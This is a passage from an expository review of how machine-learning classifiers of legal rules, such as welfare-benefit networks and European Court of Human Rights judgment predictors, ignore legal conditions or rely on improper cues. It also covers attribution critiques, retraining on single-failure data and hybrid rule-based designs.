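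The result is partly reassuring for the benefit networks. The multi-failure generator can produce every combination of feature values, so data of unlimited size would have no ring-like gaps. Single-failure data do have such gaps, because nobody in them fails two conditions, and most real files will have them too. Shuffling fills the gaps with claimants such as married six-year-olds with full contribution records. A score that depends on how a network treats these claimants may be correct about the function but of little interest to a benefits office.

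### What the critics have proved

A group of logicians has made the more radical objection that Shapley values are the wrong measure of importance even when computed exactly. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) call a feature relevant to a decision if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee that decision, whatever values the other features take.

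One example is a decision tree with four yes/no features. It outputs 1 when feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. When all four are 0, it outputs 0. Changing feature 1 leaves that output at 0, but changing any one of the others makes it 1. The only minimal set of features that guarantees the output is 2, 3 and 4, so feature 1 is irrelevant to this decision. Yet feature 1 has a Shapley value of 0.17, which is larger in absolute terms than the −0.12 that each of the others has.

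Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features.

| Problem, in at least one case | Share of functions |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature scores exactly zero | 11.90% |
| An irrelevant feature has the highest score of all | 1.90% |

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, showed that these problems exist. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports similar problems in practical decision trees.

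A defender of SHAP can argue that the score of 0.17 correctly measures feature 1's contribution relative to the background population, whereas relevance concerns what could change one particular decision. The tree outputs 1 in three of all sixteen cases and in three of the eight where feature 1 is 0, so that value raises the chance of a 1. Marques-Silva and Huang reject a related defence based on the sign of the score, because feature 1 plays no part in producing this 0 or in changing it.

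I think the critics have the better argument for a claimant who wants to know why she was refused, because she needs to know what would have made a difference in her case. But most of their examples are harmless for someone checking whether a network uses a feature at all. Feature 1's non-zero score is correct for that purpose, since the tree does use the feature in other cases. Sex is likewise irrelevant to the decision about the 84-year-old, but a sound network must use it in other cases. The 11.90% figure is the one that matters for finding ignored conditions, because it counts functions in which a relevant feature can score zero. Looking at many cases instead of one removes much of the risk of being misled by such a score.

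Marques-Silva and Huang also report experiments in which the SHAP tool's output had little or no correlation with exact Shapley values. If that held generally, it would undermine every chart in the 2021 study. But the charts agree with the dedicated tests on several points, such as the neglect of distance after 2,400 multi-failure cases, so the estimates on those points can't have been just noise.

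*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers what a user can infer about a network's behaviour near a given case. Suppose one network approves everyone aged 60 and over, and another approves people between 30 and 70. If age is the only feature and is spread evenly from 0 to 100, each network approves 40% of claimants, and a claimant of 62 gets an age score of 0.6 from both. But at 75 the first network would still approve her and the second would refuse, so a user cannot tell from the score which network is in use.

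Their theorem generalises this to all methods that are complete and linear, which includes SHAP. (Linear here means that, if the features don't interact, each gets the score it would get on its own.) Any test for a particular behaviour that uses only the scores satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of finding it absent when it is absent. Each is taken for the network where it is lowest. Random guessing does equally well. The proof requires a class of networks flexible enough to represent simple piecewise linear functions, and a feature with more than a few possible values. It therefore covers age, capital and distance but not the spouse condition.

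A worst-case theorem doesn't show whether attribution methods fail on ordinary trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Five of the datasets were tabular, including one on credit approval. For each dataset, they sampled 20 test cases and used the attribution scores to infer whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. Inferences from SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. LIME and other local methods did much better on some of the tabular data.

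These questions concern changes of up to about 10% of a feature's range, such as whether £500 more in savings would matter. Whether a network would refuse a 40-year-old and whether it uses distance at all are two other questions. The result therefore doesn't contradict the finding that SHAP exposed the neglect of distance, but it counts against using the scores to advise a claimant on what to change.

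*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated and equally good models can rely on different ones, no single ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable from one model to another, and complete. The proof is a few lines long, and Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified it. If age and contribution record are correlated in benefits data, the rankings for two equally accurate networks might put them in opposite orders. That would be a serious problem for someone using the ranking to learn what matters in the law. It matters less to an office checking one network, because the ranking should change if a retrained network relies on different facts.

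### Repairing the scores or asking a different question

The critics have also proposed repairs. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) and *The Explanation Game* (2025) both trace the problems to the function v in the formula, not to Shapley's way of dividing the total. The standard v is an average output. *The Explanation Game* replaces it with one that depends on whether a set of fixed features is sufficient for the decision. In the simplest version, v is 1 if the set guarantees the decision and 0 otherwise. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) requires that a feature score zero if and only if it is irrelevant.

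This version correctly gives features 2, 3 and 4 of the decision tree 1/3 each and feature 1 zero. But it doesn't solve the problem that Steging and colleagues found. For the wife of an in-patient 10 miles away, both features must be fixed to guarantee approval whether the network switches at 50 miles or at 30, so each feature scores 1/2 in both networks. The new scores also can't distinguish the five-out-of-six classifier from the correct rule, because each condition scores exactly 1/6 under both, whereas the standard scores differed slightly.

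The minimal sets behind these scores are more informative than the scores. The correct rule guarantees approval only if all six conditions hold, but any five are enough for the five-out-of-six classifier. If an explanation lists five conditions and leaves out age, the claimant would have been approved at any age. This is direct evidence of an ignored condition, which a reader can find just by noticing that a legal requirement is missing from the list. However, finding such sets requires exact logical reasoning about the classifier, which can take a great deal of computation for complex models.

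Marques-Silva and Huang also define contrastive explanations, which are minimal sets of features whose change would alter the decision. For an eligible claimant, failing any one of the six conditions changes the decision under the correct rule, while the five-out-of-six classifier changes its decision only if two fail. If the explanation also includes the value at which the decision changes, it exposes wrong thresholds. For the wife of the in-patient, it would give a threshold of 30 miles instead of 50, which none of the scores revealed.

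The simplest way to find such changes is to try them. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this where no better method is known to work, and they calculate how many model runs it needs. For ten features, roughly 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90% probability and no false alarms, whether a 5% change in a feature moves the output by more than 1%. This assumes that the output cannot change faster than the features do, which would not hold for a network with a sharp legal threshold. Still, 20,000 runs is a modest number for a small network. Steging and colleagues ran 40,000 cases in their age set alone.

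A dedicated test set is this kind of direct questioning, with questions drawn from the law. Attribution is still useful before that stage, because it covers all 64 features at once and can draw attention to a fact that nobody thought to test. The tester has to write a test for every fact that the law requires, whatever its score, but should start with any that score no higher than noise.

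## Training data and model designs that restore the missing condition

The most direct remedy is to train the network on cases in which the missing condition decides the outcome. Bench-Capon tried this in 1993 by retraining the same three networks on 2,400 cases in which each ineligible claimant failed exactly one condition.

With the new training cases, the one-layer network improved from 72.25% to 97.91% on single-failure test cases, and the two-layer network improved from 76.67% to 98.08%. On the ordinary test, the one-layer network stayed at 99.25% and the two-layer network went from 98.90% to 99.00%, so that test alone would not have revealed the improvement. The three-layer network never got much above 80% and did not converge.

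### Thresholds in the wrong place

After retraining, age, sex, distance and patient type all affected the output, but some thresholds were wrong. The network accepted women from about 45 and men from about 50, both fifteen years too early. At 40 miles it accepted the spouses of both in-patients and out-patients, although an out-patient's spouse has to live at least 50 miles away. For in-patients, the distance curve was almost exact.

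A network can misplace the pension age by fifteen years and still decide 98% of single-failure cases correctly, because only a twelfth of those cases fail on age. If the ages are spread evenly, thresholds of 45 and 50 misjudge about 24% of that twelfth. This is 2% of the whole set, roughly the entire error that Bench-Capon reports. A total score on single-failure cases still averages over six conditions, so it can hide a badly placed threshold in one of them.

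Both mistakes favour the claimant, and the make-up of the training set may partly explain why. If the 1993 program drew its values as the 2021 one did, the set contains about 15 eligible women for each year of age from 60 upwards, but only one or two women for each year below 60 who fail on age alone. A network whose output rises gradually with age makes fewer errors if it approves a few women in their fifties than if it refuses many in their early sixties. The same imbalance exists on either side of 50 miles. This explains the direction of the mistakes better than their size, because the 1993 age curves were fairly steep. Bench-Capon does not explain the fifteen years, but he did conclude that the quality of the rationale depends on the share of boundary cases in the training set. The obvious next step would be to add claimants just below the pension age.

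### Retraining with more data, and what it costs

Steging and colleagues repeated the retraining in 2021, with 50 runs for each setting. The table gives the mean accuracy of their one-layer networks in per cent.

| Training cases | Ordinary test | Single-failure test | Age and sex | Distance and patient type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 multi-failure | 98.97 | 72.39 | 52.14 | 50.05 |
| 2,400 single-failure | 96.13 | 90.51 | 86.40 | 85.77 |
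| 50,000 multi-failure | 99.80 | 80.98 | 60.22 | 64.44 |
| 50,000 single-failure | 99.64 | 98.53 | 98.51 | 97.17 |

Training on 2,400 cases raised the scores on the two dedicated sets by about 35 points each. The distance curve now turned at 50 miles, the correct threshold. The age curve did not turn at 60 for women and 65 for men until the networks were trained on 50,000 single-failure cases. A network that applied the women's threshold to everybody could score at most 97.5% on the age set. The networks trained on the larger set averaged 98.51%, so most of them had learned separate thresholds for men and women.

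The gain on single-failure cases was smaller than in 1993, when networks trained on the same number of cases reached about 98%. The reason is unclear because most of the 1993 training settings are unknown. In the 2021 study, Steging and colleagues report that networks with three hidden layers scored much like the others with single-failure data.

Retraining lowered ordinary accuracy, as the first column of the table shows. With 2,400 cases, accuracy fell from 98.97% to 96.13%, so somebody choosing between the two networks by ordinary accuracy would have kept the one that ignored the distance condition. With 50,000 cases, that network still scored higher, but the gap shrank to 0.16 points.

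The lost accuracy probably comes from a new kind of error, with nearly all of the mistakes being refusals of eligible claimants. Ineligible claimants in the ordinary test fail four conditions on average, and a network that recognises most single failures will rarely miss all four. The wrong refusals would amount to almost 8% of eligible claimants, whereas a network whose only fault is ignoring conditions refuses none of them. A benefits office that retrained on so few cases would avoid many wrongful payments but would start refusing some eligible people. The 50,000-case networks largely avoid this, with wrong refusals of at most about 0.7%.

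Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the claims that come in. Suppose a share t of them resembles the single-failure test set and the rest resembles the ordinary one. The two networks trained on 2,400 cases make equally many errors when

$$98.97(1-t) + 72.39\,t = 96.13(1-t) + 90.51\,t$$

which gives t ≈ 0.14. Above 14%, the retrained network is more accurate overall. For the networks trained on 50,000 cases, the break-even share is only 0.9%.

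Each of these training sets contains only one kind of case, so the experiments don't show how few single-failure cases an office would need to add to its ordinary files. Mixing the two is probably how anyone would do this in practice.

### The four-step method and the right to a fair trial

In 2023, Steging and colleagues added retraining as a fourth step to their three-step evaluation method and named the result Tailored Rationale Evaluation and Improvement. If a network does badly on some of the dedicated test sets, the tester designs new training data around the conditions it handled poorly, trains the network again and repeats the tests.

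They tried the method on their model of Article 6, the right to a fair trial, which legal experts had helped to write out as a hierarchy. The bottom level has 32 yes/no facts about a case, called factors. These determine 14 intermediate concepts, which determine the five issues that must all be true for a violation. The cases are artificial because legal experts would have to annotate real judgments by hand to extract the factors.

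The original training set had 5,000 cases, half of them violations. In the other half, at least one issue was false, and usually several were. The tailored set had the same size and balance, but exactly one issue was false in each case without a violation. The table shows the average Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over 100 runs.

| Test set | After original training data | After tailored training data |
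|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 99.49 | 99.90 |
| Only issue 1 can fail | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Only issue 2 can fail | 99.80 | 100.0 |
| Only issue 3 can fail | 93.09 | 98.34 |
| Only issue 4 can fail | 99.99 | 100.0 |
| Only issue 5 can fail | 94.94 | 99.08 |

Issue 1 depends on a single factor, and issues 2 and 4 each require three factors to be true together. Issues 3 and 5 are more complex. Tailored training removed about three quarters of the shortfall on issue 3 and four fifths on issue 5.

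These networks never ignored an issue, though. A network that ignored issue 3 would answer "violation" to every case in the dedicated set for that issue and score an MCC of zero. With classes of equal size, a score of 93.09 would correspond to about 96.5% accuracy. The experiment shows that tailored data can help networks better learn a condition they had learned weakly. The evidence that networks can recover a condition they had missed altogether still comes from the distance condition of the welfare benefit.

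Accuracy on the ordinary test set also rose here, from about 13 errors in 5,000 cases to two or three, while in the welfare experiments it fell. The dedicated test cases follow the same pattern as the tailored training cases, with at most one issue false, so a network trained on the tailored cases should do well on them. The ordinary test set does not follow that pattern, so the improvement on it is useful evidence.

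The method also depends on the tester's understanding of the law, because any condition the tester forgets is missing from both the tailored training data and the dedicated tests.

### Small, inconsistent and incomplete data

Legal datasets are rarely as clean as these, so Steging and colleagues repeated the Article 6 experiment with three kinds of damage to the training data, applied one at a time. They left the test cases undamaged.

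The training sets ranged from 10 to 40,000 cases. More data improved both the ordinary score and the scores on the five issues. The tailored networks consistently scored higher than the original ones, with the widest margin on small datasets. This is encouraging for law, where only a few hundred decided cases may be available.

For the second, they flipped a percentage of the factors between true and false but left the verdicts unchanged. A case altered this way may contradict the law, just as an old judgment may contradict the current reading of a statute. The tailored networks did better on the ordinary test when fewer than 30% of the factors were flipped, and they did better on the issues up to about 40%. At around 50%, all the scores collapsed, as expected when each recorded factor is as likely to be wrong as right.

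Steging and colleagues conclude that tailored data help regardless of the amount of inconsistency, since real files seldom have more than 30% of their facts wrong. Their curves support a narrower claim, because the advantage disappears when inconsistency is high. A factual error is also more likely to make the verdict wrong in a single-failure case than in an ordinary one. If issue 1 is the only false issue in a case, flipping its one factor produces a case in which all five issues hold but the recorded verdict is still "no violation". In a case with three false issues, that verdict would still be correct after the same flip. An office that builds tailored data from its own files therefore has more reason than usual to check the facts in them.

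For the third, they set a percentage of the factors to 0.5, halfway between false and true, to represent "unknown". Scores on the ordinary test and on the issues fell as more facts went missing, and reached zero when every fact was unknown. The tailored networks did better at every level before that.

Two features of the design limit this result. Steging and colleagues erased facts at random, but they point out that in practice the missing facts should mostly be irrelevant, because a court needs the relevant ones to decide. The test cases were also complete, so the experiment shows how networks learn from incomplete cases but not how they decide them. The paper gives the size of the damaged training sets for the second and third experiments as 50,000 cases in one place and 5,000 in another.

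### Other learning programs on the same benefit

Another possible remedy is to replace the network with a program that produces readable rules, so that people can at least see when a condition is missing. Several researchers have tried such programs on Bench-Capon's benefit.

Bench-Capon, Coenen and Leng (2000), in *An Experiment in Discovering Association Rules in the Legal Domain*, applied a technique that shops use to find products customers buy together. An association rule states that records with certain attributes usually have another attribute too, and its confidence is the percentage of records with the first attributes that also have the other. The experiment used 1,200 cases without noise features and grouped ages into under 60, 60 to 65, and over 65.

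The program found that claimants under 60 never qualify, nor do those who live far from an in-patient. It found no other ground for refusal with full confidence, mainly because it could only relate attributes that are present, and so could not express an absence such as "not the patient's spouse". Recording each fact twice, once as true and once as false, would have solved this. The program did detect that sex matters, which most other learners missed, because the middle age band isolated the claimants it affects. Part of the evidence was a rule, with only 76% confidence, that certain men aged 60 to 65 do not qualify. The three exceptions were men of exactly 65, so inspecting them revealed the true threshold.

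The program also found five rules for approval with 100% confidence, and Bench-Capon and colleagues call all five valid. One approves women aged 60 to 65 who have four particular contributions and meet the spouse, absence and capital conditions, regardless of distance. All 25 matching women in the data qualified, but the rule would also approve a woman who lives too far from her husband's hospital. Like a network, a readable rule with perfect confidence can omit a condition when nobody in the data fails on that condition alone.

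The table compares this program with HeRo and CN2, the two other rule learners for which Možina and colleagues give results.

| Program | Help from people | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association rules | Noise removed, thresholds supplied | Age with sex, distance for in-patients | Most other grounds for refusal |
| HeRo | Thresholds supplied | Spouse, absence, capital, age 60, distance for out-patients | Contributions, distance for in-patients, sex |
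| CN2 | None | Spouse, absence, capital, age 60, one contribution rule of ten | Distance, most contribution rules, sex |
| CN2 with explanations | Seven explained cases | The same, plus distance and approximate contributions | Sex |

No program found all six conditions, and those given the most help came closest. Explanations also made CN2 more robust to noise. Možina and colleagues replaced a share of the recorded decisions with random ones, so 20% noise means about 10% wrong decisions. With 20% noise, CN2 decided 88.7% of the test cases correctly, and the version with explanations decided 92.0% correctly. The seven explained cases stayed free of noise, which gave the version with explanations some advantage.

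*PADUA* (Wardeh, Bench-Capon and Coenen, 2009) addressed a related problem, in which officials apply the rule wrongly. The study used a fictional housing allowance with five conditions and two offices that misapplied them in different ways. One office paid men from the age of 60 instead of 65. The other took an exception meant for members of the armed forces abroad and also applied it to the merchant navy and the diplomatic service. A third of the decisions in each office's files were wrong.

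In their system, two programs debate each new claim. Each program mines association rules from one office's files and uses them as arguments, for instance by proposing a rule or pointing to a fact that makes the claim an exception to it. Averaged over the ten trials, the system decided about 95.5% or 93% of claims correctly, depending on which office's program argued for payment. A decision tree trained on the combined files did about as well, deciding up to 95.9% correctly.

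The debate best corrected one office's systematic error when the other office's program argued for payment. When the program for the office that had misread the armed-forces exception argued for payment, the system decided 68% to 79% of the claims about that exception correctly, compared with 88% to 100% when the other office's program did. The correction depends on the offices making different errors. If both ignored the same condition, neither program would have any cases to support an argument for it.

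The most instructive failure involved the contributions condition, which here requires contributions in three of the last five years. A man had paid in only two of those years and in one earlier year that didn't count. The programs argued about single years for 30 moves and then wrongly approved him. When they first held a separate debate on whether he had enough contributions, they settled that in five moves and refused the claim in three more. Someone had to tell the system to treat contributions as a separate question. Identifying such questions requires some legal analysis, but much less than writing a complete set of rules.

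### Letting a written rule decide

The separate debate is a simple version of a more general design, in which a learning program establishes whether each condition holds and a written rule combines the answers. *Hybrid Neuro-Symbolic Models for Ethical AI in Risk-Sensitive Domains* (2025) describes hybrids of this kind, with a neural layer that extracts features from the data and a symbolic layer that applies explicit rules to them. For the welfare benefit, the network would produce six probabilities, one for each condition, and the rule would multiply them:

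$$P(\text{eligible}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_6$$

A low value for any condition is then enough for a refusal, so a good contribution record cannot make up for being too young.

Even so, the design does not guarantee that the network learns every condition. Suppose the training program sees only the final decisions. For an ineligible claimant with the usual training loss L, the correction to the age probability is proportional to

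$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p_1} = \frac{p_2\, p_3\, p_4\, p_5\, p_6}{1 - P(\text{eligible})}$$

If the claimant is not the patient's spouse and the network already puts the probability that they are at 0.001, the correction for age is about 0.001 or less, however wrong the age probability is. Once the network has learned some conditions, it therefore receives little correction on the others, as in an ordinary network.

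The remedy is to train each part on its own answers, with a record for every claimant of whether the age condition holds, whether the spouse condition holds, and so on. The network can then learn about age from every claimant who is too young, even if the claim also fails other conditions. In 2,400 multi-failure cases with the 2021 ranges, about 820 claimants fail the age condition, but only one or two fail on age alone. This training requires six recorded answers per case instead of one.

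A strict rule also compounds the network's errors, because misreading one condition is enough to reject an eligible claimant. If the network reads each condition correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it reads all six correctly for only 88.6% of eligible claimants. Accuracy on the ordinary test would be about 94%, well below the 99% of a network that ignores two conditions. On single-failure cases the hybrid would score about 93%, against roughly 72% for the original networks. An office that compared the two on ordinary accuracy would again choose the wrong one. The hybrid's errors are easier to correct, however, because the file shows which condition the network misread, and officials could check any condition to which it assigned a middling probability.

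### Penalising the wrong grounds during training

A different design leaves the network in charge of the whole decision but penalises it for depending on the wrong facts. The training program adds a second term to the loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda \sum_{k \in N} \left( \frac{\partial p}{\partial x_k} \right)^2$$

Here N is the set of features that should not matter, the derivative measures how strongly the output p responds to feature k, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty suits an image classifier that relies on snow in the background. In the benefit data, it would discourage the network from using the 52 noise features, which might remove one way to fit awkward cases without learning the conditions.

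A penalty for relying on improper grounds would not by itself restore the age condition. The network that ignores age relies on the spouse, contribution and capital conditions, which are all proper grounds, so the penalty would not apply. Rewarding the network for responding to age is no simple solution either. For an 84-year-old woman, a small change in age should make no difference. The output should respond to age only when the claimant is close to the threshold and meets the other conditions, and a training program that can identify those claimants could simply train the network on them.

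Možina and colleagues found a more effective form of the constraint for their rule learner. When an expert has explained a case, at least one learned rule must cover that case and contain all of the expert's reasons. In their example, a bank approves credit for Mrs Brown, who is rich and blonde. If the expert explains that she got the credit because she is rich, the program can't explain her case by hair colour alone. This constraint addresses an ignored condition by requiring the right ground to be present. It doesn't exclude wrong grounds, so a rule that requires Mrs Brown to be both rich and blonde would also pass.

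### Whether anyone who can repair the network needs it

All of these repairs rely on knowledge of the rule, so they face the same objection as dedicated test sets, that someone who knows the rule could write it down and do without the network. The objection is correct for the experiments described here. Steging and colleagues concede that the written model of Article 6 they used to generate their cases would beat their networks on performance, rationale and explanation. They make a similar point about Dutch tort law, where a lookup table would probably be enough if all 1,024 possible cases were available. An office that has age, capital and marital status in a database and applies a statute with six clear-cut conditions should use a short program. The experiments use known rules because nobody could check the repairs otherwise.

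The objection is weaker when someone knows only part of the rule, such as a pension age that applies alongside an undefined requirement of "good cause". The office could then add the altered files that test a network on age to its training data, labelled as refusals. With 1,200 approved claimants, this would produce 1,200 cases that fail on age alone. None of the studies discussed here tested this, but it follows the same principle as single-failure data. It is simpler to check age in a separate line of code and leave only good cause to the network, and this is the better choice whenever the known condition can be checked separately from the unknown ones.

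Knowing the rule also doesn't help much if nobody has recorded the facts it applies to. The Article 6 model needs answers to 32 questions about each trial, and judgments don't list them. In a benefits office, the evidence on whether two people live together as a couple may consist of letters, bills and a visiting officer's notes. A written rule can't be applied directly to these documents, so a network that extracts the facts from them is useful even to someone who knows the law perfectly. The hybrid design fits this situation best, because the network extracts the facts and the written rule ensures that every condition is applied.

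Living together is also a harder example than pensionable age. Možina and colleagues point out that officials in several countries decide it by weighing factors, none of which is necessary or sufficient. A case that fails exactly one condition therefore has no clear meaning. Training on single-failure cases works for strict requirements, but for concepts like this one somebody would still have to judge examples one at a time.

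Finally, some people train a model on decided cases to find out what officials actually do. Bench-Capon and colleagues give this as a reason for mining legal data, since the rule officials follow in practice may differ from the statute and may be biased. Retraining on cases built from the statute would be a mistake for that purpose. If officials have been overlooking the age condition, a faithful model of their decisions should ignore it too, and retraining would remove the pattern the investigator wanted to find.

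## Ignored conditions in court-decision classifiers and language models

Over the past decade, researchers have trained many classifiers on published court judgments, mostly to predict how a court will decide. They often use judgments from the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, reviewed 171 papers on predicting court decisions and counted at least 27 about this court.

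The tests that exposed the ignored conditions in the welfare-benefit networks are hard to repeat on real judgments. The benefit data recorded twelve relevant facts per claimant in fixed columns, and the artificial Article 6 cases each consisted of 32 yes/no facts. Real judgments are written in prose, so a classifier has to find the facts before it can apply a rule to them. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) collects recent freedom-of-expression cases in which the facts and the relevant national law run to about 5,000 words per case.

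The rule itself is also open to dispute. Article 10 of the Convention protects freedom of expression. A state may interfere with it only if the law provides for the interference (L), the interference pursues a legitimate aim (A) and it is necessary in a democratic society (N). With I for an interference, the rule is

$$\text{violation} \iff I \land \lnot (L \land A \land N)$$

Two lawyers can agree on every fact of a case and still disagree about whether a restriction was necessary, so no program can generate new cases and label them correctly, as Bench-Capon's program did for the benefit rule.

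A tester could instead look for real judgments that depend on a single condition. But when the Court finds that an interference had no basis in law, it normally stops without deciding whether the interference was necessary. Editing real cases is slow. The tester has to change every date in the file to turn an eight-year trial into an eight-month one, and a lawyer then has to judge what the Court would have decided.

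### What the classifiers read

Most systems read the "facts" section of a published judgment. Medvedeva and McBride object that this text does not exist until the court has decided. The parties dispute the facts and witnesses change their accounts. The court then settles what happened and reports only what bears on the rules it considers relevant. Only 12 of the 171 papers used information available before the decision. In one earlier experiment they cite, a network had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.92 on facts from final judgments but 0.64 on facts published before the decision.

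The court's selection also affects which conditions a classifier can learn. If nobody disputes that the law provided for an interference, a judgment may cover the point in one sentence. The classifier then has little text from which to learn that condition, just as the benefit data contained few informative cases about age.

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2023), in *Taking the Law More Seriously by Investigating Design Choices*, studied how much such choices of input and measure matter. They used 14,910 cases from the Court, 81.55% of which ended in a violation. A program that always predicts "violation" has an accuracy of 81.55% and an F1 score of 89.8%, which would have beaten the best published result at the time, but its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is zero. They balanced the two outcomes for most of their experiments and trained four kinds of classifier. Three use counts of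 words and phrases, and the fourth is BERT, a neural network already trained on large amounts of general text.

One experiment compared the judgment's procedure section, which covers how the application went through the Court, with its facts section, which covers what happened to the applicant. The table gives the MCC for all articles of the Convention together.

| Classifier | Procedure only | Facts only |
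|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 38.8 | 45.6 |
| Naive Bayes | 42.9 | 48.2 |
| Random forest | 45.3 | 50.9 |
| BERT | 42.4 | 45.5 |

Classifiers that never saw the facts kept between 85% and 93% of the score of those that did. Steging and colleagues conclude that the facts are the most important part, but the small gap seems more striking. How an application moved through the Court is not a ground for finding a violation. The section describing this process contains some legitimate information, since it usually mentions what the applicant complained about, but it also gives the applicant's nationality and lawyer, which should not affect the outcome.

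The study's reported accuracies for all articles together, 69.3% to 72.6%, seem to come from the procedure section alone. On balanced data, accuracy is roughly (100 + MCC)/2 per cent, and applying this formula to the procedure-only scores gives the reported accuracies to within a tenth of a point. Including the facts would have added only about 1.5 to 3.5 points.

The study also reports that MCC ranks the classifiers differently from accuracy. This looks like a slip, because the MCC values in the main comparison are shifted one column from their articles. When the values are realigned, the two measures rank the classifiers almost identically, as expected with balanced classes.

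BERT is also limited to reading 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). Most cases are far longer, so it reads only the beginning. If the evidence on a condition comes later in the text, BERT ignores that condition however well it was trained.

### A requirement that never failed in training

The same study contains the closest thing to an ignored condition in real court data. Steging and colleagues trained nine specialist classifiers, one per article, and combined them into a system that answered "violation" if any specialist did. A specialist in the right to a fair trial should answer "no violation" when a case has nothing to do with a trial. But all its training cases concerned that right, so it had no chance to learn this.

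With support vector machines as specialists, the system wrongly predicted a violation in 1,138 (64.6%) of the 1,761 test cases that had none. Its overall accuracy works out to 88.9%, lower than the 91.4% a program would get by always answering "violation". Some of the errors must come from specialists that misclassified cases under their own article, but the published counts do not separate these from the rest.

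The researchers tried to fix this by adding cases about other articles, labelled "no violation", to each specialist's training data. The number of cases in which the system wrongly found a violation barely changed, going from 1,138 to 1,139. Overall accuracy rose by about a point, but only because the system recognised more of the real violations. The researchers had added just enough cases to balance the classes, so adding more might have worked better. Still, the result suggests that adding the missing kind of case does not always help as much as it did with the welfare benefit.

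### Cues that have nothing to do with the law

*Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (Santosh, Xu and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest evidence that classifiers of this kind use improper cues. The paper examines a well-known dataset of about 11,000 cases, 7,000 of which are used for training. In 2,600 of the training cases, the Court declared the application inadmissible, for example because it came too late, and never considered whether the applicant's rights had been violated. The dataset nevertheless labels these cases "no violation".

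These documents also lack a separate procedure section, so the paragraph numbers in the facts start lower. The text almost always opens with a standard sentence about the applicant's name, nationality and legal representation. A network can use either clue to recognise an inadmissible case without using any information about the complaint.

The network used the paragraph numbers in the case texts to make its predictions. When the researchers deleted these numbers from the test cases, its macro-F1 score (the average of the F1 scores for the two outcomes) fell from 81.2 to 51.2, about what random guessing would achieve. Inserting the single word "represented" into the facts of a case with a violation reversed the network's prediction.

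To remove such cues, they first trained simple decision trees to find the words that best predicted the outcome, and an expert on the Court marked the ones with no legal relevance. They then trained the main network alongside helper networks, which learned to predict the marked words, the accused state and the length of the text from the main network's internal values. The training rewarded the main network for predicting the outcome and penalised it when the helpers predicted accurately.

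The researchers judged the result by comparing the paragraphs that most influenced the network's prediction with those an expert had marked as relevant. They scored each paragraph's influence using integrated gradients, an attribution method. If the expert had marked six paragraphs, for example, they took the network's six highest-scoring paragraphs and counted how many were the same. The table gives this overlap as a percentage, along with the macro-F1 score for the predictions.

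| Task | Overlap, random paragraphs | Overlap, original network | Overlap, cues removed | Macro-F1, original | Macro-F1, cues removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation | 28.2 | 29.7 | 34.5 | 81.2 | 81.5 |
| Which articles the applicant invoked | 36.7 | 39.1 | 44.8 | 68.4 | 66.8 |
| Which articles the state violated | 36.7 | 40.1 | 46.0 | 58.8 | 58.1 |
| The same, with the invoked articles known | 36.7 | 41.4 | 44.9 | 68.2 | 69.3 |

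The original network's focus overlapped with the expert's by at most five points more than a random choice of paragraphs did, with standard errors of about three points. Removing the cues raised the overlap by four to six points but hardly changed the prediction scores, so those scores would have given no reason to prefer the better network. Each task had only 50 annotated test cases, and nobody knows how closely two experts would agree.

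Even perfect overlap with the paragraphs the expert marked would not show that a network uses every condition, because a single paragraph may bear on several requirements. Removing a bad cue also doesn't make a network use a condition it ignores, just as a penalty on noise features would not have made the benefit networks use the age condition.

Santosh and colleagues reported one score that resembles a single-failure test. It counts as negatives only the cases in which the applicant invoked an article and the Court found no violation of it, leaving out the easy cases that had nothing to do with that article. On the last task in the table, excluding those easy cases lowered the original network's score from 68.2 to 59.0. Readers still can't tell from this score which legal requirement the network misjudged.

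### Leaked outcomes in employment cases

*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026), a study of 33,158 claims from 13,253 British employment tribunal judgments, suggests that the problem is not limited to one court. The classifiers read a few words describing each claim and a summary of the facts, about 80 tokens long on average, and predicted whether the claimant won, lost or got some other result. Human annotators thought that the text revealed the outcome in about a quarter of the test claims.

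The researchers then asked a language model which of 5,000 three-word phrases disclosed the outcome. It picked 200, including "respondents failed to". A classifier given only these 200 phrases outperformed doctoral students in employment law who had read the same short summaries. This classifier could hardly have been checking legal conditions such as whether the employee had filed the claim in time. But when the researchers removed the 200 phrases and retrained the full classifier, its score barely fell.

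Watson and colleagues take this as a sign that useful legal information remains after the leaks are removed. They may be right, but their list of leaks is not very reliable. In a sample of 30 phrases, the language model's labels of which phrases were leaks matched a law professor's only 53% of the time and a doctoral candidate's 67% of the time. Some of the 200 phrases may be harmless, and the other 4,800 may include many real leaks. Either error would make the remaining text look more informative than it is.

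### How well prediction works now

Early accuracy scores overstated how well classifiers predicted court decisions. *The Judge Variable* (2025) reports that a 2016 study reached 79% accuracy on 584 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, but that critics using similar methods on larger datasets consistently got lower figures. Steging and colleagues point out that the 2016 classifier also used parts of the judgment that did not exist before the decision.

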